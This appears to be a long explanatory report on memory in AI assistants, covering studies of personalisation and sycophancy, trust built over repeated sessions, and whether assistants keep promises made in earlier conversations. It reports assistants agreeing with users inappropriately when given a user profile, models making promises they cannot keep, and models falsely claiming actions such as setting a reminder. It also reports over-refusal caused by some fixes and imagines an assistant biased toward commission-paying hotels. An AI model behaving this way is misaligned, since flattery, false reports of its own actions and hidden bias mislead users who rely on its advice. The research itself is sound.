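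Seven points is much less than the 45 that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini, but the two figures measure different things. The seven-point figure is an average over 14 models, some of which hardly ever agreed inappropriately, and over many kinds of claim. The 45-point figure comes from one model and ten quarrels, with an instruction to personalise. Both experiments found that a profile of the actual user can make a model more likely to agree. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so no single number will describe "the effect of memory".

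Neither experiment shows whether the model changed its position or only its manner. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured the two separately in nine models, as epistemic alignment (whether the model adopts the user's beliefs and drops its own position) and affective alignment (warmth, validation and hedging). They described each user with a randomly generated persona (age, education, personality and so on), and a judging model compared the personalised answer with a generic one. A result of 50 per cent means that personalisation made no difference.

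On questions from the same Reddit forum, the personalised answer was more validating 64 per cent of the time and more hedged 68 per cent of the time. The share for assigning responsibility was 50.3 per cent, so the personalised answers were softer in tone but blamed the user about as often. On open questions about personal problems, personalised answers were again warmer, but they were more accepting of the user's framing than the generic answers in only 27 per cent of comparisons. In debates, by contrast, when the user simply declared strong disagreement, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position 73 per cent of the time.

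Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the role the model takes on. As an adviser, it uses personal details to diagnose the problem, and as a peer, it uses them to avoid conflict. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't vary the role while keeping the topic fixed, so the topic could be the cause instead. In longer debates of ten rounds, run with one model, adding a persona didn't significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position unless the objections drew on the persona's supposed personal experience.

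Both studies used quarrels from the same forum, yet Kelley and Riedl's finding on blame seems to contradict that of Jain and colleagues. Differences in design could explain this. Kelley and Riedl gave the models random traits without saying how to use them, while Jain and colleagues used profiles drawn from students' own chats and told the models to personalise. The studies also had no models in common. Giving the same models both kinds of profile, with and without the instruction, would probably settle the matter and wouldn't be expensive.

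### Adapting to a person without changing the verdict

Anyone who turns memory on is asking for different answers. A vegetarian who gets the same recipes as everyone else gains nothing from memory, so a large Δ may just mean that the feature works. On this view, researchers who treat the answer without memory as the standard should use the answer with memory instead, because the other was written without information about the user.

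The objection is right about many of the changes. Memory should affect tone, so that someone who dislikes small talk gets a brief reply. It should also affect what is relevant, such as which parts of Singapore a photographer hears about, and add constraints such as a diet, a budget or the need for car seats. It shouldn't change the assistant's judgement of a fact or of who behaved badly, unless the memory contains evidence on that question. One way to check is to imagine an adviser with no wish to please and ask whether the stored fact would change their conclusion. Such an adviser would take a heart condition into account when discussing the midday walk, but not the user's pride in the itinerary. The Meta researchers' measure already meets much of the objection because it counts only inappropriate agreement.

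The line is harder to draw when the remembered facts are themselves evidence. Whether someone was wrong to skip a friend's party may depend on whether the friend had cancelled on them three times that year. An assistant that remembers the cancellations is better informed, but it has heard about them only from the user. After months of such accounts, it could reason soundly and still judge the user leniently because its evidence is one-sided. The student experiment avoided this problem because its ten quarrels had nothing to do with the students' lives.

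By choosing what to include, an assistant can also make a judgement for the user without saying anything false. Hindustan Times describes a user who once mentions worrying about money and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot steers towards better-paid jobs and away from ones that might suit the user more. This respects a constraint if money is still the main concern, but if the worry passed long ago, it distorts an important decision in a way the user cannot notice. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who keeps memory turned off, says in the article that it steers results and that "we don't really know how much".

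Tone is also a problem. Kelley and Riedl point out that people may mistake a warm, hedged answer for agreement even when a careful reading shows none. If the criticism is so gentle that the user misses it, the effect is practically the same as if the assistant had changed its verdict. Users' trust in an assistant that seems to know them may affect how closely they read its answers, but none of these experiments measured that.

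People disagree about how an assistant should respond to a user's political and moral values. Someone may reasonably want a tax policy explained in terms of what they care about. But if they hear only that explanation for a year, they could end up with a narrower view of the subject than someone the assistant has no memories of would get. Jain and colleagues think some mirroring may help in personal advice but be out of place in politics. They want models to recognise a user's views and, where appropriate, introduce others.

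They also suggest using the comparison as a safeguard. A model could draft an answer without the user's history, compare it with the personalised one and reconsider wherever the conclusions differ. Users can try a crude version by turning memory off and repeating an important question a few times. For a developer, the check would require generating a second answer. It would also flag justified changes, such as those due to the heart condition, along with sycophantic ones, such as those due to the wounded pride, so something would still have to judge whether the memory was a good reason for the change.

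## How trust grows over repeated sessions and when it is justified

A user may check an assistant's answers less often after six months than in the first week. This can be sensible, because six months of answers are evidence of what the assistant does well, but it can be a mistake if the user has grown comfortable without finding out whether the advice is good. The main studies of repeated use measure users' comfort far more than the quality of the advice.

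### Trust, reliance and justified trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable by depending on someone else for something important, without being able to monitor or control what they do. It names three qualities that make people in organisations worthy of trust. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting good for the person who trusts, apart from any personal gain. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

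The account also fits software, with some adapting. For a traveller who wants a hotel in Singapore, ability means the assistant can pick out the hotels with strong air conditioning. Benevolence means it recommends the hotel that suits the traveller best, even when its provider would earn a commission on another. Integrity means it applies the same standards every time, for instance by admitting when it is unsure. All three can be patterns in the assistant's behaviour, so none requires it to have feelings.

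In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that influences, but does not determine, whether a person relies on a system. A traveller in a hurry may book the hotel an assistant suggests with little trust in the suggestion, while one with a free afternoon may trust it and still phone the hotel to check. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little don't use it where it would help. Trust can also be more or less specific. Someone who trusts an assistant with recipes but not with drug doses has more specific trust than someone who simply finds it reliable.

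*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini et al., 2024) examines when such trust is justified. It separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment, meaning that it acts in line with the user's interests and values. It also covers trust in the developer, and looks for evidence in the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. In short, trust is justified when it matches how competent and well-intentioned the trusted party is in the matter at hand. It can match by luck, as when a user believes everything an assistant says about Singapore and the assistant happens to be excellent on that subject. Without evidence, though, that user won't notice if the answers get worse.

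### Ten daily sessions with a voice agent

*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 university students who talked to a voice agent, InteLLA, once a day for ten days, for about five minutes each time. InteLLA ran on GPT-4o-mini and searched its record of earlier conversations at every turn. From the second day on, it opened by mentioning something the student had talked about before.

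After each session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7. The score for perceived memory combined two of them, that the agent remembered past conversations and that it understood the student. Two others measured comfort with disclosure, both on a wide range of topics and on deeply personal matters. The rest covered familiarity, conversation quality and enjoyment. Only comfort with disclosure rose reliably, by 0.081 per session, or about 0.7 from the first session to the last. Perceived memory stayed flat, although the agent had more to draw on every day.

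To find out what carried over from one session to the next, the researchers used a lagged regression, which predicts the next session's rating from the current one. Suppose a student feels remembered on Tuesday and is more comfortable opening up on Wednesday. Feeling remembered may have helped, but the student may also be an open person in general, may already have been comfortable on Tuesday, or may be getting used to the agent as the days pass. The regression has a term for each of these:

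C_{i,t+1} = α_i + β M_{i,t} + ρ C_{i,t} + γ s_t + ε_{i,t}

C_{i,t+1} is student i's comfort with disclosure in the next session, and M_{i,t} is perceived memory in the current one. α_i is the student's general openness, ρ is how far comfort persists from one session to the next, γ is a steady drift over the sessions s_t, and ε_{i,t} is everything else. The coefficient β is the link between feeling remembered now and being comfortable next time, with openness, persistence and drift held fixed.

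The estimate of β was 0.165, so a student who rated memory two points higher on Tuesday would report about a third of a point more comfort on Wednesday. If the coefficients are standardised, as one table in the paper indicates, these units are standard deviations rather than scale points. Perceived memory had no significant direct link with enjoyment in the same session or the next. Any benefit seems to have come through disclosure, because students who felt remembered were more comfortable opening up the next time and enjoyed that session more.

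Rating conversation quality one step higher went with 0.430 more enjoyment in the same session, but the estimated effect on enjoyment in the next session was close to zero (−0.032). Sumida and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a good conversation doesn't carry over to the next session. Their results for enjoyment fit that conclusion, but those for comfort with disclosure are less clear. There, the estimate for conversation quality was 0.170, slightly larger than the one for memory but too uncertain to be statistically significant. A study with more students might find that good conversations also encourage later openness.

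The memory score may also be a poor measure of memory. Students who had enjoyed a session or felt familiar with the agent gave it higher memory scores the next time, and one of the two statements used for the score is about being understood. On a standard index of overlap, where 1 means that two ratings can't be told apart, memory and conversation quality scored 0.98. The index was 0.75 for changes from session to session, which are closer to what the regression uses.

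The largest limitation is that every student used the agent with memory, so the study can't isolate what memory causes. The regression compares sessions in which a student felt more remembered with sessions in which the same student felt less remembered. Something else that varied from day to day, such as the student's mood or the topic, could have raised both the memory score and the later comfort. The study also didn't measure trust with a questionnaire, which the researchers leave for future work.

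### Trials lasting three to five weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on repeated use, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 completed four weeks of daily conversations with ChatGPT, exchanging over 300,000 messages. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants assigned personal topics might, for example, ask ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for.

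Participants were randomly assigned a voice and a topic, so differences between those groups are evidence of cause and effect. Their level of use was not assigned, so the last column of the table shows only a correlation.

| Outcome at four weeks | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | One standard deviation more daily use |
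|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (scale 1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (scale 1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

All of these effects are small. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it, and problematic use means compulsive use that harms other parts of life. Heavier users also socialised less with other people. Heavy use of ChatGPT may have made them lonelier and more dependent, or they may have used it more because their lives were getting lonelier. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but this doesn't show whether later increases in loneliness led to heavy use or resulted from it.

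The randomised columns compare people with equal daily use, but the voices led people to talk longer (6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.35 with text). Because the assignment changed daily use, holding it constant weakens the protection that random assignment gives. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

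*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion report on the trial, mentions that memory was on in both the text and voice conditions. The trial therefore did not measure what memory adds. ChatGPT's memory was also still the older list of saved notes, and because participants used new accounts, the list covered at most four weeks.

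Phang and colleagues also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months, using automated classifiers to detect emotional cues such as affection or requests for support. For most users, these cues were rare and stayed level or declined, but a small minority showed more of them over time. The researchers had no information about these people's lives, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot was responsible. The tracking lasted longer than any of the trials and covered people who chose to use the product, but data on what they said to ChatGPT don't show whether they were right to rely on it.

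The four-week trial asked about trust only at the end. Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted ChatGPT more also had higher emotional dependence (by 0.13) and slightly more problematic use. They rightly present this as a hypothesis for later studies, because trust could lead to dependence, dependence could lead people to report more trust, or a warm feeling towards the chatbot could raise both scores. The trial's outcome measures did not include the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice, so we can't tell which participants trusted it too much.

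Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the comparison that the larger trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. This result rules out large changes, but a trial of this size could easily miss effects as small as those in the table.

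The chatbot didn't prove habit-forming either. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 Replika users had kept using the chatbot at all, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players who had kept playing. People who choose a companion chatbot themselves may well behave differently from people paid to try one.

Participants in this trial who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but seeing it that way was not linked to their scores on a separate scale of social health. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis, in which 118 people had seven short chats with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks and disclosed less as time went on. Repetition alone evidently doesn't make people open up, though the two chatbots differ in too many ways to attribute the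 different results to memory.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-week study by Microsoft and university researchers. They asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about matters such as stress, health and relationships, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The researchers used stratified sampling to balance the groups for gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions.

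Attachment to the assistant rose by 61 per cent in the active group and by 28 per cent in the other, a difference of 33 percentage points. Both increases were from a low starting point. At the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached, and one of them attributed this to "ChatGPT knowing so much about me". Perceived empathy rose by 26 points more in the active group. Dependence did not differ significantly between the groups, with an estimated difference of −0.7 points and a margin of error of about 11 points either way. People can therefore grow attached to an assistant within five weeks without a detectable rise in dependence, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

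None of these experiments compared an assistant with memory to the same assistant without it. Researchers could do this by giving all participants the same model, randomly switching on cross-session memory for half of them, and keeping the rest of the product identical for several months. Even then, a questionnaire could show whether memory raised trust, but not whether it did so by making the assistant more useful or merely by making it seem more attentive.

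### When reliance grows and accuracy doesn't

Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 practical questions a month. In the first month the user acts on 60 of the answers, and in the sixth month on 90. Throughout, 80 of the 100 answers are right. (These numbers are invented.)

The 90% is the share of answers the user now acts on, and the 80% is the share that are right, so the 10-point gap doesn't show that the user relies on the assistant too much. Suppose the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones and has no better source. Out of 100 answers, acting on 80 picked at random would mean following 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Acting on all 100 would mean following 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones, which is better unless mistakes do serious harm. Calibrated reliance therefore depends on which answers the user follows and how much harm the mistakes do.

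| | Month 1 | Month 6, if the user follows more of everything | Month 6, if the user has learned to spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 48 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| All answers followed, out of 100 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

A user who follows more of everything gains 24 right answers a month and 6 wrong ones. This user is worse off if a wrong answer does, on average, more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, which is unlikely for restaurants but quite possible for medicines. A user who has learned to spot errors follows 32 more right answers and 2 fewer wrong ones, and is better off however harmful the wrong answers are. This user still follows 10 wrong answers, because they follow 90 in total and only 80 are right. Total reliance and the assistant's average accuracy are the same in both cases, so a study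 that recorded only those two figures couldn't distinguish the two users.

Asking users how often they think the assistant is right would help show whether their growing trust is justified. If the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time throughout, and a user guesses 60 per cent in January and 80 per cent in June, the extra reliance reflects learning. A guess of 95 per cent in June would be overtrust by 15 points. Trust can justifiably rise even when the assistant hasn't improved, because the user may have started with too little evidence.

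An assistant's average accuracy can also hide a subject on which trusting it would be a mistake. Suppose it answers 72 of 80 everyday questions correctly (90 per cent), but only 8 of 20 medical questions (40 per cent). Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, yet it is wrong on most of the medical questions. Users tend to find out quickly that a restaurant has closed, but they may never learn that a supplement did nothing. Their own experience is therefore most informative about the questions with the least at stake.

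The steady 80 per cent is also an assumption. If memory makes an assistant more likely to agree with its user, as it did with some models in the sycophancy tests, its accuracy on personal questions could fall while its answers become more pleasant to read.

### Forty good answers and a conflict of interest

Suppose the traveller has had 40 good answers in a row, about recipes, train times and spreadsheet formulas. This is useful evidence about how the assistant will handle more questions of the same kind, though it is weaker than it feels. An assistant that fails a fraction f of the time gives 40 good answers in a row with probability (1 − f)^40. That probability is still 0.05 when f ≈ 0.07, so the record is compatible with an assistant that fails about one time in fourteen.

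Now the traveller asks for a hotel, and the assistant's provider earns a commission on some hotels and not on others. Compare two assistants. One always recommends the hotel that suits the user best. The other favours the hotels that pay, but otherwise behaves in exactly the same way. On an ordinary question, each gives a good answer with the same probability p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the traveller has the biased assistant, after 40 good answers, are

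(odds before) × (p / p)^40 = (odds before) × 1

The 40 answers do not change the odds that the assistant is biased, and neither would 4,000. They are evidence of its ability, but the hotel question depends on its benevolence. Cases with a real conflict of interest are far more informative. If a biased assistant would favour the paying hotel half the time, each fair recommendation in such a case halves the odds of bias. Five of them would reduce a suspicion of 10 per cent to below half of 1 per cent.

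People judge character from small things, with some reason. Someone who returns a borrowed pen is probably a little more likely to return a borrowed car. The same may be true of assistants, since a developer that trains for honesty in small matters may also care about it in large ones. If so, the two values of p differ slightly, and the 40 answers are some evidence of honesty in larger matters. The inference is weaker for an assistant than for a person because a company can add an instruction that takes effect only when a certain product comes up, and the user would see no sign of it in the recipes.

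The user also has trouble recognising the informative cases. A hotel chosen for its commission may be pleasant, and the traveller never sees the better one that the assistant left out, so they count the recommendation as one more good answer. This supports Manzini and colleagues' point that evidence has to come partly from outside the relationship. Users can learn things they wouldn't learn from months of pleasant sessions by looking at how the company makes its money and how the assistant behaves when testers deliberately set up a conflict of interest.

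### Which measurements bear on justified trust

The most direct evidence of whether trust is justified is the assistant's accuracy over time, provided that someone checks its answers against an independent standard and reports the results by subject. Users' own ratings are a poor substitute. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 19 people used a companion agent with memory for 14 days, over 1,093 sessions. The researchers compared the agent's estimates of how users felt with what the users reported. How well understood people felt had little to do with the size of the agent's errors. They felt understood when it explored their situation and acknowledged their emotions. Over the two weeks they also rated its guided conversations as more helpful, which may reflect better guidance or greater comfort with the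 agent.

Reliance on wrong advice distinguishes the two users in the table. Researchers can measure it by placing known, harmless errors among an assistant's answers and recording how often people act on them in the first month and in the sixth. They would have to tell participants about the errors afterwards. None of the trials above used this method. Chandra and colleagues came closest by asking people whether they relied on AI for important decisions, and found no significant difference between the groups. But that question doesn't distinguish reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

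Repair after an error depends on whether the assistant retains the correction, which affects how much trust is justified, and whether the user gets over the mistake, which affects how much trust they feel. If the traveller says that the trip has moved to August and the assistant plans for July again a week later, its memory deserves less trust. Forgotten corrections were among the faults that hurt personalisation in the study by Quan and colleagues. In the ten-session study, enjoyment returned to its earlier level after 11 of 21 sharp drops. After InteLLA forgot the name of one student's cat, the student gave up on building a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. Trusting the agent's memory less was reasonable after that mistake, and a user who forgave it at once would not have been better calibrated.

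Disclosure is a fairly good sign of felt trust, because people who reveal something private make themselves vulnerable in the sense that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe. After five weeks of social and emotional use, the active group in Chandra and colleagues' study reported a larger increase in comfort with discussing health and personal struggles than the other group did. Quan and colleagues cite a study of CareCall, a public-health check-in service whose long-term memory supported greater disclosure about health. These findings don't show that the trust was deserved. The information people disclose can help the assistant give better advice, but it also makes a misuse of trust more harmful.

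Dependence is not a measure of either kind of trust, since people can need something they distrust, or fully trust an assistant they rarely use. But it affects justified trust indirectly. To keep their trust calibrated, users have to be able to respond to evidence that the assistant is unreliable, by checking its answers more often or going elsewhere. Someone who would find it distressing to stop using the assistant is less free to do that, even after noticing that its advice has got worse.

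## Whether assistants keep commitments made in earlier conversations

In March, a user who is paying off two loans tells an assistant, "Warn me before I take out another one." The assistant answers, "I will." In September, the user opens a new session and asks which of two car finance offers is cheaper. If the assistant compares the offers correctly but leaves out the warning, it has broken its promise, but someone who read only the September transcript would find nothing wrong.

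An assistant makes a commitment when it says it will do something for the user later, under stated conditions. Calling this a promise describes what the assistant's words lead the user to expect, whether or not the model intends anything. People act on that expectation. A user who thinks the assistant will warn them about a deadline may not write the deadline down anywhere else, and can end up worse off than if the assistant had said no.

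### The parts of a commitment

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a definition from older research on software agents, which has six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here x owes y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x from it.

| Part | Question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| x, the debtor | Who owes it? | The assistant |
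| y, the creditor | To whom? | The user |
| α, the action | What will the debtor do? | Warn the user |
| φ, the condition | When does it come due? | The user is about to take out another loan |
| δ, the window | By when? | Before the user signs |
| ρ, the release | What cancels it? | The user says the warning is no longer needed |

Filling in the table shows that the two sentences in March left two points unclear. The user may or may not count car finance or a new credit card as a loan, and "another one" could mean only the next loan or every loan from now on. If the assistant had asked about both in March, the answers would have settled them. Because it didn't, there may be no fair way to say in September whether it kept its promise.

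The condition attached to a commitment also determines what the assistant needs to keep it. The assistant has to give the loan warning when the user talks about borrowing, so it needs memory but never has to start a conversation. Nothing the user types will trigger "Remind me on 1 June to check my interest rate", so for that the assistant needs a scheduler that runs it on the day. If the user signs at the dealer's desk without telling the assistant, no memory system could have helped. The assistant would have broken its promise only if it had agreed to watch the user's accounts.

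Some researchers use "commitment" for things that aren't promises to a user. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) uses it for constraints that a model must respect during a single task, and *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the plot rules of an interactive story.

### From March to September

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to act at the right later moment without being asked. Retrospective memory is recalling a fact when a question calls for it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological account in which an intention has four phases: a person forms it, retains it, recognises the moment for it and carries it out. For an assistant, it helps to add a fifth phase, because understanding a request and storing it are separate operations.

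The assistant first has to make the promise, which means treating the March request as lasting and agreeing only to what it can do. Then the software has to record it. A note such as "has two loans" or "worries about debt" leaves out the promise. The record needs the action and the condition, as in "warn the user before any new borrowing".

The store then has to keep the record for six months. During that time a background process may merge it with other notes, shorten it to "careful with money" or drop it. If the user reports in June that one of the loans is paid off, the software might mistakenly delete the warning when it corrects the number of loans.

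In September the assistant has to recognise that a question about car finance meets the condition. For that to happen, the software must supply the record and the model must connect the question to it. Finally, the assistant has to act in time and clearly enough for the user to notice. The user may miss a warning in the last line of a long price comparison.

Suppose each of these five steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. (The 95 per cent is invented.) The chance that all five work is

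0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The user therefore gets the warning about three times in four, even though each step looks reliable. To reach 95 per cent overall, each step would have to work 99 per cent of the time. In practice the steps may not be independent, because a vague promise is harder both to record and to recognise. Depending on how much the failures overlap, the overall rate could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent.

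A single unreliable step limits how often an assistant keeps its commitments. If it recognises the moment to act only half the time and each of the other four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, it will keep about 41 per cent of them. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 50 per cent.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Assistants sometimes make promises they have no way to keep. Tang and colleagues call these empty commitments, meaning promises of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or runtime (the software that decides when the model runs and what it can reach) can carry out. For example, "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty if the chatbot runs only when the user writes, because it won't be running when the reminder is due. A promise can also be empty because the assistant lacks the tool, as with "I'll email you the summary", or because it depends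 on someone the assistant can't instruct, as with "A colleague will call you back".

Two related failures leave the user with the same false belief. In a false claim of action, the assistant says it has done something it hasn't, for example "Reminder set" when it set no reminder. In an unanchored promise, the assistant makes a promise and has the right tool to keep it, but doesn't use the tool. A commitment is anchored if the assistant makes the tool call needed to keep it in the same turn. The March reply "I will" is empty if the assistant has no cross-session memory, unanchored if it has a memory tool but doesn't call it, and anchored if it calls the tool.

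To measure these failures, the researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for later action. The requests were for reminders, for news of an event, for a call from staff, for something to arrive later, or for the assistant to remember a fact next time, such as a shellfish allergy. The models answered them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had the basic tools plus one more ability: scheduling, memory across sessions, or passing a case to human staff. Half the runs included a short description of what the model could do after the conversation ended. The other half did not, which is how companies usually deploy models.

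Four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), given no tools and no description, failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, ranging from 35.5 per cent for the best model to 59.7 per cent for the worst. Most failures were empty commitments, and 8.7 per cent of all responses falsely claimed that something was done. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of responses and usually told the user plainly that it couldn't do what they asked.

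The loan request resembles requests to remember something for next time, which had the worst results. Without tools or a description, the open-weight models failed on 82 per cent of them, compared with about 19 per cent of requests to watch for an event. These models seem to promise to remember something more readily than they promise to watch for something. Even with memory added, the assistant said it had saved something when it had not called the memory tool in 10.4 per cent of all responses.

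Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest adds the paragraph of facts about the runtime. A stricter one tells the model to call the right tool at once or say it can't help. The third runs a checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. Each fix can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines a request it could have carried out. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

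| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Describing the runtime, giving stricter instructions and rewriting the reply all work best when the assistant can't do what the user asked. When a scheduler was available, describing the runtime made no measurable difference, and the stricter instructions made models turn down reminders they could have set. Rewriting did better, but it only corrects the wording. It changes "I'll remind you at nine" to say that no reminder exists, but it doesn't set one.

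The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol needs caution because that model also judged every response in the study, including its own, and ran with different settings from the other four models. Two human annotators checked 300 of the open-weight models' responses and found the judge too severe, often marking a reply as an empty promise when they read it as a refusal or a question. If all the disputed failures were false alarms, the 45.9 per cent would fall to about 31.5. The annotators did not check GPT-6.1 Sol's responses, so nobody has tested whether it judged its own as severely. Even so, more lenient judging of its own responses would not easily explain the gap between 31.5 and 4.4 per cent.

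The failure rates also don't measure how often users receive empty promises, since every request in the test invites one. The researchers' best estimate for a sample of chat logs from 2023 and 2024 was about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, because people rarely asked those chatbots to do anything at a later time. People probably ask more often now that assistants offer memory and reminders.

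Commercial memory makes anchoring harder to judge. The checker counts a promise as anchored if the model called a suitable tool, whatever the model wrote with it, so a note saying "has two loans" would pass. In a product that builds its memory by background synthesis, the model may call no tool in March, but the software may still record the request that night. The assistant could then keep the promise, although nothing in the March session shows that it will.

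### Knowing a fact and acting on it

An assistant may have an earlier request in its context window and still not act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,265 short tasks. In one, based on Yo-Yo Ma leaving his cello in a taxi, the user mentions putting a cello in the boot, talks about unrelated things, and then writes "I've arrived". A good assistant reminds the user about the cello without being asked. Other tasks involve deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work and temporary shortcuts in code.

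The researchers tested three versions of the situation. In the simplest, the message that should prompt the reminder contains nothing else. In another, it also contains an unrelated request. In the third, the user has already dealt with the problem, for example by taking the cello out, so the assistant should not mention it. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each version.

| Model | Reminder due | Reminder due, with another request | No reminder due |
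|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

GPT-5.2 almost never missed a needed reminder, but it also gave one in about six in ten cases where the user no longer needed it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that highly proactive models follow a crude rule of always reminding. If so, the 98 per cent overstates how well GPT-5.2 distinguishes needed reminders from needless ones. For the loan user, a needless warning takes a few seconds to read, but if warnings appear whenever the user mentions money, the user may be skipping them by September.

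The older models had the opposite fault, and a second request in the message made it much worse. The September session is an example, because the user asks for a price comparison and the assistant can provide it in full without mentioning March.

To check whether the models had lost the information, the researchers ended the same conversations with a direct question, such as "Where is the cello?" GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of these questions correctly, even when the conversation ran to 100,000 tokens. Yet it gave unprompted reminders in over 90 per cent of the shortest conversations and under 40 per cent of the longest. The model still had access to the information in the long conversations, but it often didn't use it unless asked.

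Unlike the cellist, the loan user asked for the warning outright. When the researchers added an explicit request to the tasks about objects and changing situations, GPT-4.1's success rose from 57 to 100 per cent in short conversations, and from 31 to 81 per cent in conversations of 40,000 tokens. When the final message contained a distracting request, success in the long conversations was only 41 per cent, even with the explicit request. Asking clearly therefore helps the loan user a great deal, but much of the benefit can be lost depending on how the loan question is asked.

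### Why a search can miss the moment

In TriggerBench's main tests, the whole conversation fits in the context window. A commercial assistant that searches old chats first has to find a request made in March, using what the user types in September.

Suppose the user writes, "The dealer says I can drive it home on Saturday for $240 a month. Which colour holds its value best?" The message describes a loan without using the word "loan". As in the Singapore example, the software ranks the stored notes by their cosine similarity to the message. In this made-up example, the message's vector is (3, 1, 0).

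| Stored note | Vector | Similarity | In the top 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a used estate car | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | yes |
| Prefers dark colours | (2, 2, 0) | 0.89 | yes |
| Warn before any new borrowing | (0, 1, 3) | 0.10 | no |

The search worked as designed. It found the notes most similar to the message, which is mostly about a car. A message that mentioned "car finance" would probably score higher against a note about borrowing. But many triggers don't resemble the original request in wording or subject. Connecting them requires reasoning (paying monthly for a car means borrowing), which similarity search doesn't do.

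Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to have this property. In three of the five groups, more than 94 per cent of the triggers shared no content words with the statement they related to. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with the full conversation, then with various memory systems instead. It was correct 60.0 per cent of the time overall with the full conversation and 51.6 per cent with a simple search. Two more elaborate systems that also depend on search scored 53.2 and 41.4 per cent. Only one system beat the full conversation, scoring 62.3 per cent. It always keeps a short list of important facts in the model's context, so the model has them whatever the search returns.

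That result suggests keeping standing requests in the memory profile rather than in the searchable store. But a profile also leads assistants to bring up personal facts where they don't belong, as Brian Del Rosario's chatbot did with his divorce. A list of only current commitments, each with its condition, would be shorter than a general profile, and the model could use the conditions to judge when to stay quiet. A developer could also have the software add related terms when it writes the record, such as "car finance, credit cards, overdrafts, paying in instalments", so that a later search has more to match.

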